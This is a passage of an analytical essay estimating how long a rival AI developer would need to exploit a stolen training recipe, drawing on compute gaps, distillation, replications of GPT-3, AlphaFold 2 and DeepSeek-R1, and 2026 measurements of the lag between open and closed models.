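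A rival that wants to do more than repeat the leader's last run has to understand the stolen code well enough to change it. How long this takes may depend on the pace of AI research. Automated tests can show what each part of the code does, and a program can search for good settings without anyone understanding the design in detail. If learning depends mainly on such tools, it should speed up as AI research does. But if engineers have to develop an intuition for the new design, learning may take about as long as it does now, even if research goes much faster.

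The difference would matter a great deal if research accelerated. While the rival spends $S$ months learning, the leader makes $vS$ months of progress at today's pace, where $v$ is the leader's speed and equals 1 today. Suppose $S$ is three months and the leader's speed doubles. If the rival also learns twice as fast, it needs 1.5 months, and the leader still makes three months of progress. If the rival still needs three months, the leader makes six months of progress, so a modest skill delay could protect a leader much better than it does today.

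The main reply is that a thief can copy software exactly. Laser builders failed to match each other's devices partly because they did not know which properties mattered. Collins mentions a British group that built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't find out why it failed and gave up. A thief who copies code gets every setting written in it, including those whose importance the leader's engineers have never noticed. Programmers can also compare two copies of a program line by line and find any difference.

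Testing software also costs much less than testing a jet engine, which engineers have to build before they can find out whether it works. A rival can use stolen code to train a small model and check its loss curve against the leader's records. If the curves differ, the rival can change one setting at a time and train the model again. Its engineers can quickly gain some of the experience they lack this way.

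Some problems appear only at full size, so small tests can't reveal them. In an example from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, a single H100, a common AI chip, fails on average once every 50,000 hours, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour. Epoch AI still concludes that such failures will not limit the size of training runs, because engineers can save checkpoints in the chips' own memory. A thief could also copy the software that does this.

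A rival with different chips gains less from an exact copy of the leader's code, because it has to change the code before running it. This puts it closer to the position of the laser builders, who had seen a working device but could not reproduce every detail that made it work. A lack of training skill is therefore more likely to cause a long delay for this rival than for one that can run the code unchanged.

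## The view that computing power matters more than either

A rival that knew everything the leader's engineers know might still fall behind if it had far fewer chips. More computing power lets a developer train larger models and test more ideas, so it may matter more than either written secrets or unwritten skill.

Mertens and colleagues' comparison of 809 models provides some of the best statistical evidence for this view. The top scorer in the first year of their data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and by early 2025 it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used an estimated 5,000 times as much computation in training. GPT-4.5 scored about 2.5 points higher in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones), and they divided this improvement by source. The extra computation alone added 2.9 points, methods that spread across the industry added 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added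 0.3. GPT-4.5 was also less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 was relative to Meta's, which subtracted 1.3. A tenfold increase in computation adds about 0.8 points, so OpenAI's advantage was worth only a little more than a doubling of computing power.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently agrees. In *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*, the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) published extracts from a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, in which Liang says that his company trails the United States in resources but hardly at all in people. He puts its computing power at about 20,000 high-end Nvidia chips or their equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's at about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

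*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic. Liang was also raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to blame a shortage of chips. He says in the same extracts that even if a company told others everything about its finished model, they would still find it hard to run, because they might get some details wrong. Running a model is easier than training one, so he seems to think that unwritten details matter too.

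### Competing with a tenth of the chips

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, published in April 2026, Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could compete. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer in their position can invent better methods, copy the leader's methods or train on the outputs of the leader's models. These narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader, since a technique that makes both twice as efficient leaves the gap at tenfold.

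Epoch AI thinks invention probably favours the leader, even though a shortage of chips pushes researchers to find efficient methods and DeepSeek has found several. Testing whether a method works at scale takes a lot of computing power, and some methods, such as the transformer, help more as training runs grow. The leader can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

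Copying works better, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, partly because the leader copies too, especially from followers that publish their models. Epoch cites one economics paper in which a 10 percent increase in other firms' research on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2 to 3 percent. This is only rough evidence that knowledge from competitors has a modest effect, because market value is a very different measure from computing power.

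A follower with perfect skill would still trail by about three months, the time Epoch AI allows for a new training run. Someone who saw only the two release dates could easily mistake this lag for a skill delay.

### What a follower gains from the leader's outputs

Distillation is the most promising of the three for a follower. Epoch AI guesses that it can make training several times as efficient, though the evidence is patchy:

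- When developers distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller Qwen models, the saving in computation was severalfold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test.
- The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit.
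- OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models that OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although some mini models do much worse on tests of factual knowledge.

*Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports a similar range. Its small distilled models cost two to ten times less to train than comparable ones, not counting the cost of training the teacher model. But the developers had the teacher and could see the probability it gave to each possible next word. A rival that queries a model over the internet usually sees only the text.

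Some people who train models think Epoch AI's estimate is too high for today's methods. Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a teacher model's outputs mainly give a reasoning model a good start. Beren attributes the large gains to the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

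Distillation also takes skill. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, notes that a teacher model's outputs sometimes make the student worse, and that working out how to use them is a research problem. So a follower that distils successfully already has some of the judgment that a thief might lack.

Epoch AI concludes that the three methods together probably don't close a tenfold gap, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, a gap of about 3.3 times remains. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the follower would need about six months to close the rest. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, so a shortage of chips could explain nearly all of the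 lag. But at a threefold yearly gain, the same calculation gives 13 months. The 'skill delay' $S$ could therefore be close to zero, but the calculation can't establish this because its result depends too heavily on the assumed rate.

### Experiments as a way to buy skill

If followers could copy what works, they should need few experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) tested this in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using figures that MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed when they went public. They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs and compared it with the company's total R&D computing spending. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

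| Developer | Period | Total spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Zhipu AI | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip some experiments, but Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide error margins.

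This experimenting both builds skill and makes up for a missing recipe, so the last column gives a rough upper limit on what each company spent on computing to build skill. The limit is high because the column also covers synthetic data and unreleased models, yet it is only 2 to 4 percent of OpenAI's yearly spending on R&D computing. A well-resourced rival could easily afford that, though learning to train larger models than MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's might cost more.

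The same figures support the view that secrets matter. About 90 percent of OpenAI's spending went on something other than final runs, and Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns what works could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. A stolen recipe that made all of that other work unnecessary would cut spending by a factor of ten, which is as large as the gap that Epoch AI thinks followers can't close. The real saving would be smaller because a thief would still have to produce data and run some tests. But Epoch AI's doubts about copying concern followers who rely on rumours and public information, and a thief with the full recipe would know much more.

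A poorly funded rival would still be unable to afford enough computing power. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, more than three times what MiniMax spent on all its R&D computing in a year.

### How much an insider's knowledge is worth

Secrets would also matter little if outsiders soon heard them anyway. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck guesses that the private information he would get from working at a leading AI company is as useful as knowing now what he would otherwise learn 2.5 months later. Company staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

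He thinks algorithms and architecture have been the least important part of that information. Open models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data, so the leaders probably don't have many important secrets. Insiders also mainly know their own company's methods. He lists some exceptions, including the Chinchilla result, which people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew before Google DeepMind published it. OpenAI also kept its first reasoning model secret for about ten months.

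If a rival would otherwise hear a secret through gossip 2.5 months later, stealing it saves about 2.5 months however long the skill delay is, because the rival needs the same practice either way. But the 2.5-month figure doesn't transfer easily to a rival developer. Buck counts only information that helps make AI safe. He gives little weight to architectures and training settings because they rarely affect what he knows about that risk, but a rival would want exactly those details. He also constantly talks to researchers at the leading companies, so he would gain less from a job there than someone in another country would.

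A footnote in the post mentions a weakness in his argument from open models. The developers of these models probably relied heavily on distillation, so their methods may be further behind than the models' scores suggest. One reader of Buck and Anders also had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the wider research world, although these secrets spread more freely between companies.

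Another reader pointed out that someone with passive access to all of a company's information would gain less than someone who could run experiments there. A crystal ball would not give Buck any practice in training models, so his figure of 2.5 months leaves out tacit skill. The post is therefore evidence that secrets are worth less than Aschenbrenner thinks, but it provides almost no evidence about $S$.

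### When the rival has enough chips

Most of this evidence concerns developers that are short of chips, and a well-resourced rival by definition is not. The regression that Mertens and colleagues used shows why that matters. For two models from the same period, it gives the difference in score (in log-odds) as

$$Y_1 - Y_2 = \beta \log\frac{c_1}{c_2} + (\nu_1 - \nu_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2),$$

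where $c$ is training computation, $\beta$ is the gain from a tenfold increase in it, $\nu$ is the developer's usual efficiency and $\varepsilon$ covers everything particular to the model. If both developers use the same computation, the first term is zero. Any difference that remains comes from the other two terms, which include secrets, skill, data and luck. Computing power explains so much of the overall variation partly because it varies so much. In their data, a model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much computation as one at the 5th.

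Some rivals are already close to equal in chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers each had the equivalent of between 600,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so the largest had less than three times the computing power of the smallest. Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, are among the five, so a shortage of chips would be a weak explanation if their models lagged far behind.

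A state could also pool its companies' computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that a single Chinese project with all the country's chips might have nearly as much computing power as one leading American company.

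The best remaining argument for a rival like this is that extra chips can make up for poor judgment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily computing power can replace human thinking in AI research, and its two models give opposite answers. In the main model, computing power can largely replace human thinking. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of leading experiments, research needs both in nearly fixed proportions. If the alternative is right, extra chips would do little for a team short of researchers, and perhaps little for one short of skill, although the estimates cover researchers' work in general, not tacit skill specifically.

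The time that extra chips save also depends on whether the rival can run its experiments in parallel. With enough chips, it can test a hundred settings on small models in the same week. But if engineers have to see one large run fail before they know what to change in the next, more chips help much less. A rival that needs three such runs, each lasting a month, has a skill delay of about three months, even if it has chips to spare.

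## How long followers took once a method was public

When a developer publishes a method, its competitors all get the recipe on a known date. The time one of them then takes to match the result, minus training time, gives an upper limit on the skill delay $S$. This is a more direct test than any comparison with lasers or jet engines. The limit tends to be too high, because papers leave out the code that a thief would have and competitors often start late. Three cases with fairly clear dates are OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

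### GPT-3

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. The paper gave the model's size, main settings and sources of training text, but OpenAI did not release the model weights or training software. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, first published by Rethink Priorities in December 2022, traced what other developers did next. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, within 7 months. Nobody completed a deliberate copy until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

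Most of those 23 months had little to do with skill, because few developers wanted to copy GPT-3 exactly. Cottier found nine similar models that came before Meta's, and the developers of each had changed something, such as the size or the language. A new result probably earns more attention than a repeated one. He estimates that Meta took 78 days from starting the project to finishing training, and Meta published four months later. By these figures, Meta started about 16 months after the GPT-3 paper appeared.

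Training took 33 of the 78 days. The other 45 covered preparation and time lost to broken machines and restarts, so $S$ was at most about a month and a half. That estimate could be too low if Meta ran some of its early experiments before the project's official start. OPT-175B was also slightly weaker than GPT-3 on some tests, and Meta could use Nvidia's free training software, which had improved since 2020.

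| Cottier's estimates, with 90 percent intervals | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Computing cost including trials | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, explain much of the fall in cost. The ratio of total cost to the cost of the final run hardly changed, however, at about 4.1 for OpenAI and 3.5 for Meta. The intervals are wide, but starting from published settings doesn't seem to have spared Meta much of the usual trial and error.

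According to Cottier, the cost of computing slowed followers most, followed by the difficulty of finding experienced engineers. Data and ideas mattered much less. He estimates that a developer with about $2 million for computing would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have afforded more failures and would have needed only about four people with two years of combined experience in training large models. A well-resourced rival could easily afford the extra $8 million, so lack of experience would not have delayed it for long.

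Google and DeepMind had enough money and engineers. Cottier thinks they mainly lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size, which they gained as soon as they read the GPT-3 paper. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with a 90 percent interval from 1 to 18 months. He started from trends in computing power, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months early, and lowered the figure after hearing from people in the field. A former Google engineer, for example, had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising.

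Those six months are an estimate of the time saved by transferring one fact that fits in a sentence. The estimate is consistent with the view that short secrets can be valuable, but it doesn't measure $S$.

Gopher provides a separate upper limit on $S$. A DeepMind researcher told Cottier that the company was already enlarging its language models before GPT-3, which gave the effort an "organizational push". DeepMind therefore worked on Gopher for more than seven months. But a well-resourced rival also has a team at work when it receives the stolen recipe, so the relevant period is the seven months after GPT-3 was published, and $S$ was less than seven months. DeepMind waited about a year after training Gopher to publish it, so an outsider would have guessed a much longer time.

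Some followers failed. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to copy GPT-3 but did not finish, mainly because it couldn't get enough chips. The developers of PanGu-alpha, a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters, trained it on too little text for its size. Cottier thinks they may have run out of time, run out of money or met a technical problem they could not fix, and considers the three about equally likely. Only the last would be a failure of skill, so his study contains no clear case of a team that had enough chips but failed for lack of skill.

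### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its results at a prediction contest became public on 30 November 2020. At that point, other researchers could learn the method from little more than a talk and a short abstract. About seven months later, a University of Washington group had RoseTTAFold, a system whose accuracy approached AlphaFold 2's. Baek and colleagues described it in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network* (2021).

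These academics had an outline of the method and far less computing power than DeepMind, but they belonged to one of the most experienced groups in the field. Seven months is therefore close to $N$, the time needed without the recipe, for a highly skilled follower with few chips. It implies that $S$ is less than seven months for a system nearly as good as DeepMind's, but it is weaker evidence about $S$ for an equally good one.

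DeepMind published the full method for AlphaFold 2 on 15 July 2021, with a long supplement setting out the algorithms step by step. It also released the trained model and the code to run it, but not the code to train it. OpenFold, an academic project, wrote the missing code and released a version trained from scratch in June 2022, 11 months later. Ahdritz and colleagues, who led the work, reported that their model matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

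Even 11 months is a loose upper limit on the delay from uncodified skill. DeepMind's own training run had taken less than two weeks, so OpenFold's developers spent most of the time on other work, including programming that someone with DeepMind's stolen files could have skipped. They also had to find computing power, which a rich company would have had from the start.

With both GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, followers reached roughly the same capability with their own designs well before anyone finished a faithful copy. Developers making a faithful copy must get the original design to work even where another would suit them better. A rival that wants only the capability can use whichever parts of a stolen recipe help, so the times for faithful copies probably overstate its delay.

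### DeepSeek-R1

R1 provides the most detailed evidence because several teams published what went wrong when they followed its recipe. DeepSeek released the model, its answer to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

The core of R1's training was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek's paper gave the formula for this, the rules for rewarding answers and the text of the prompt. It also described two approaches that had not worked for DeepSeek. But it named two settings in the formula without giving their values. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, note that DeepSeek also withheld the training data and configurations.

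The formula belongs to a method called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published a year earlier. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO compares the answers with each other. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ out of $G$ answers, the training signal for that answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

An answer that did better than its group becomes more likely, and one that did worse becomes less likely.

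Besides the full-size model, DeepSeek had applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller model that anyone could download. After more than 10,000 training steps, the smaller model scored 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Other teams could start from the same model and try to match its score.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so in *DAPO*, working at the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities. Their first run, with plain GRPO, scored only 30. They then found five changes that together raised the score to 50, and published the result on 17 March, eight weeks after R1's release.

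| Change, in the order added | What it does | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | | 30 |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores answers cut off at the length limit instead of punishing them | 36 |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely words become more probable faster | 38 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Penalizes answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every word equal weight, so that long answers count in full | 42 |
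| Dynamic sampling | Drops questions that the model always or never gets right | 50 |

These changes are easy to write down, but finding them took some diagnosis. For instance, the team noticed that the model's answers to a question were becoming nearly identical, and traced this to a cap on how much one update can change a word's probability. The usual cap of 20 percent lets a word with a probability of 0.9 rise almost to certainty, but lets one with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012, so the model was slow to try anything new. Raising the cap on increases to 28 percent eased the problem.

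The last change brought the largest gain. Yu and colleagues kept drawing new questions until they had a full batch of questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. If every answer to a question is right, every reward equals the average, so the formula gives zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happened to more and more questions as the model improved.

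They suspect that DeepSeek's paper left out critical details. Missing know-how may explain only part of the 17-point gap between their first run and DeepSeek's score. The two teams used different training questions, and researchers who propose improvements have little reason to tune the plain version carefully. Their final lead of three points over DeepSeek amounts to only about one question, since the 2024 competition had 30.

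A later, expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* lists many of the settings for this experiment. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, as Yu and colleagues did. But it allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words), while Yu and colleagues allowed 20,480. Two of their five changes dealt with answers that ran past the limit, so a higher limit might have reduced that problem.

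### A second route to the same score

Another Chinese team also reported better results than DeepSeek, on AIME 2024 and two other tests, without needing these five changes. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from the same Qwen model but used PPO, an older and more common algorithm. Their reward was simpler than DeepSeek's, with one point for a correct answer and none for anything else.

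The followers still needed some judgment. They found that two settings, which control how credit for the final answer spreads back over the earlier words, were critical and worked best at values researchers usually consider poor. Training on a small academic set of problems also soon stopped helping, so they gathered a more varied set of about 129,000.

Hu and colleagues say they needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but this doesn't show that they were far more skilled, because their steps were larger. According to the teams' published settings, DeepSeek used 512 answers per step and Hu and colleagues used 8,192. Their 1,200 steps therefore used about 9.8 million answers, while DeepSeek's first 10,000 used about 5.1 million.

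Two routes worked within about ten weeks, so it seems a competent team did not have to rediscover DeepSeek's particular tricks. There were probably several ways to make the method work, and a follower needed only one. This is good evidence that $S$ was less than two or three months for this experiment. The true figure was lower still, because those weeks included programming, gathering data and training.

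Both teams had a favourable starting point, however. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, note that most attempts to reproduce R1's training began with Qwen2.5 models, which could already follow instructions well and reflect on their own answers. They tried the method on ten models from several families and found that the models behaved differently in training. A team with a less suitable model might have needed longer, although a well-resourced rival could choose a good one.

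The followers also matched a side experiment rather than R1 itself. R1 started from DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the Qwen model. DeepSeek first tested its method on a model with about 30 billion parameters and then scaled up. The larger run may have required additional skill.

But a failed run at full size would not have taken long. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training R1-Zero, which was made by reinforcement learning alone, took about 198 hours on 512 chips. This cost about $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. A rival that already had a base model as good as V3 could have repeated the run every eight or nine days. Even if it had to find five changes one at a time, with a full run for each, it would have needed only about six weeks.

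### Copying the outputs instead of the method

Other followers skipped reinforcement learning and distilled R1, whose weights DeepSeek had released, into smaller models. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into the Qwen model, using 800,000 examples that it did not publish. The model scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, more than 25 points above its score with reinforcement learning.

In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, two projects that built their own sets of examples matched that score with models of the same size. One used 1.4 million examples and scored 72.7. The other, Light-R1, used fewer than 80,000, chosen for difficulty, and scored 73.0. A third project used only 817 carefully selected problems and scored 57.1, which was still above the results from reinforcement learning. Of the projects the survey compares, only Light-R1 and the 817-problem project reported checking properly for test questions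 in their training data, so the score of 72.7 may be somewhat inflated.

These teams needed skill in choosing examples but almost none in the method that produced R1, so their success provides little evidence about $S$.

### Help that a thief would not have

A thief would have the training code, which none of the followers above received in full. All five changes in the ByteDance table are settings or short pieces of code, so the thief would get them with the stolen files. For problems of this kind, public replications clearly overstate the delay a thief would face.

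In other ways a thief would be worse off. Public followers could learn from each other because they all worked openly on the same method. Yu and colleagues cite seven other papers by teams that had similar difficulties, and they built their system on free software, as did Hu and colleagues. Engineers working from a stolen, secret recipe cannot publish their problems and wait for someone else to solve them. They would have to rely on whatever the public literature already covered, which might be little if the method was new.

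Followers would also meet problems that complete files do not settle. Yu and colleagues warn that small differences in data or settings can grow during training, and that changes they had analysed carefully often had unexpected results. The model's score on the training questions was also a poor guide to how it did on new ones. They learned to judge whether a run was going wrong from the length and variety of the model's answers. They published this advice, so later teams could start with it, but a leader's staff may have similar unpublished habits for a secret method.

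The delay from such problems depends on how long a run takes. Training for R1-Zero was short enough for a team to fail several times and still finish within two months. If a rival had to find five problems in pre-training one after another, and could see each only in a complete run as long as OPT-175B's 33 days, it would lose about five and a half months. Engineers would normally stop a bad run early and test most changes on small models, so the real delay should be much shorter. Still, the eight weeks that ByteDance needed are a reliable limit only for methods that a team can test quickly, and a stolen recipe for a whole leading model would include some methods that are slow to test.

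## How much of today's gap between AI developers is due to skill

Replicating a published method tests only one part of building a leading model. The gap between two companies reflects the whole process, including the long pre-training runs. But that gap also depends on chips, data, staff and distillation, so we have to adjust for these before using it to bound the skill delay $S$.

### Gaps measured in 2026

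The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. By this measure, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch AI counted back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The same method had given a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

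The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from resampled results and counts an open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model has to score higher outright, the average gap is six months. The gap in points works out to a similar length, about seven months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

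In Epoch AI's data, which run from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In 2026, comparing Chinese and American models has become largely the same as comparing open and closed ones, because the best open models are Chinese. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts the Chinese lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

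Two government institutes run their own tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. In a later assessment, CAISI (2026) judged Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

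Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, has the most recent measurements. It reports that open models were about seven months behind in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months behind in October on hacking tasks.

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
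| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, combined index, 2023 to 2025 | 7 (from 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking, April to June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

The measured gap depends on the test, even for a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on a popular index from the company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI put the same model four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks, and CAISI put it six months behind overall. A difference of two or three months between two published gaps may therefore reflect only the choice of test.

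Reports that China has drawn level usually rely on narrower evidence. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a comparison of web-design code. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved exploiting a flaw in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

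Percentage gaps are also hard to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives an analyst's estimate that the best Chinese models score only 3 percent below American ones. Converting that to months requires knowing how fast the American score was rising, and on an easy test it may hardly rise at all. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expected at the end of November that China's lag would grow to as much as nine months.

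### Why release dates mislead

A leader's model exists before the public can use it. According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Let $D$ be the time between two companies' releases of equally capable models, and let $h$ be the time each company held its model back. The real gap is then

$$L = D + h_{\text{leader}} - h_{\text{follower}}.$$

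Suppose a follower matched GPT-4 with a model released ten months after it, and had finished pre-training that model two months before release. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so the follower finished pre-training 15 months after OpenAI did.

This correction is probably smaller today. Buck and Anders think competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model at first, but it published test results one month after it began using the model internally. But a company with a long lead could risk waiting again, and outsiders would then underestimate its lead.

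Followers can also tune their models to well-known tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matches American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's it matches GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick those on which V4 Pro did badly. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in CAISI's evaluation.

| Test | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
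|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 96–100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Visual puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Moving programs to another language, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly matches GPT-5.5 on the tests that every developer knows but falls far behind on the hacking and programming tests, which developers could not easily train for. The obvious explanation is that its developer tuned it for the well-known tests, but V4 Pro may instead be worse at working through many steps on its own, which the hacking and programming tests also require.

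*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern across many models, with the gap between open and closed models almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Some of that difference may arise because testers often keep private questions secret by running Chinese models through other companies' services, which may not run them as well as the developer would. UK AISI also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open models.

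Good test scores don't guarantee that a model is useful, either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, although they think Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's models so profitable. Given all this, six to eight months is probably a better estimate of the current gap than four.

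### Splitting a gap into its causes

The lag between two developers has several causes, which one can treat roughly as a sum of months:

$$L = L_{\text{resources}} + L_{\text{methods}} + S - B.$$

$L_{\text{resources}}$ is the time lost to a shortage of chips, data and researchers. $L_{\text{methods}}$ is the time lost because the follower does not know the leader's recipe and has to find its own. $B$ is the time the follower gains from outside help, mainly distillation. $L$ also includes training time.

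If $B$ is zero, $S$ can't be larger than the whole lag. But a follower that distils heavily could have an $S$ of ten months and still trail by only six. The most useful cases are therefore companies where one or two of these terms are close to zero.

### Rich companies with plenty of chips

xAI, the developer of Grok, had to build everything from scratch. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, with a founding team that came largely from other leading laboratories. It unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025, 19 months later. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 scores 138.7. OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 scores 136.6 and its o1 from December 2024 scores 142.7, so xAI was somewhere between two and five months behind. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, which scores about the same as OpenAI's o3 from April.

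Subtracting three months for a training run, Epoch AI's round figure, from those 19 months leaves at most 16 for $S$. That limit is much too high, because xAI also had to hire its staff and build a data centre. It started training at its new site in Memphis in July 2024, seven months before Grok 3, and subtracting the same three months from those seven lowers the limit to four. But the staff had spent the previous year training smaller versions of Grok and must have learned a lot from them, so four months may be too low.

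xAI also used far more computation than some of its rivals. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took $3.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about 100 times as many as the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3, which scores only 2.2 points lower. This fits the idea that a rich company can buy its way past missing methods or skill. It is only one pair of models, though, and efficiency varies widely even within one company, as Mertens and colleagues found.

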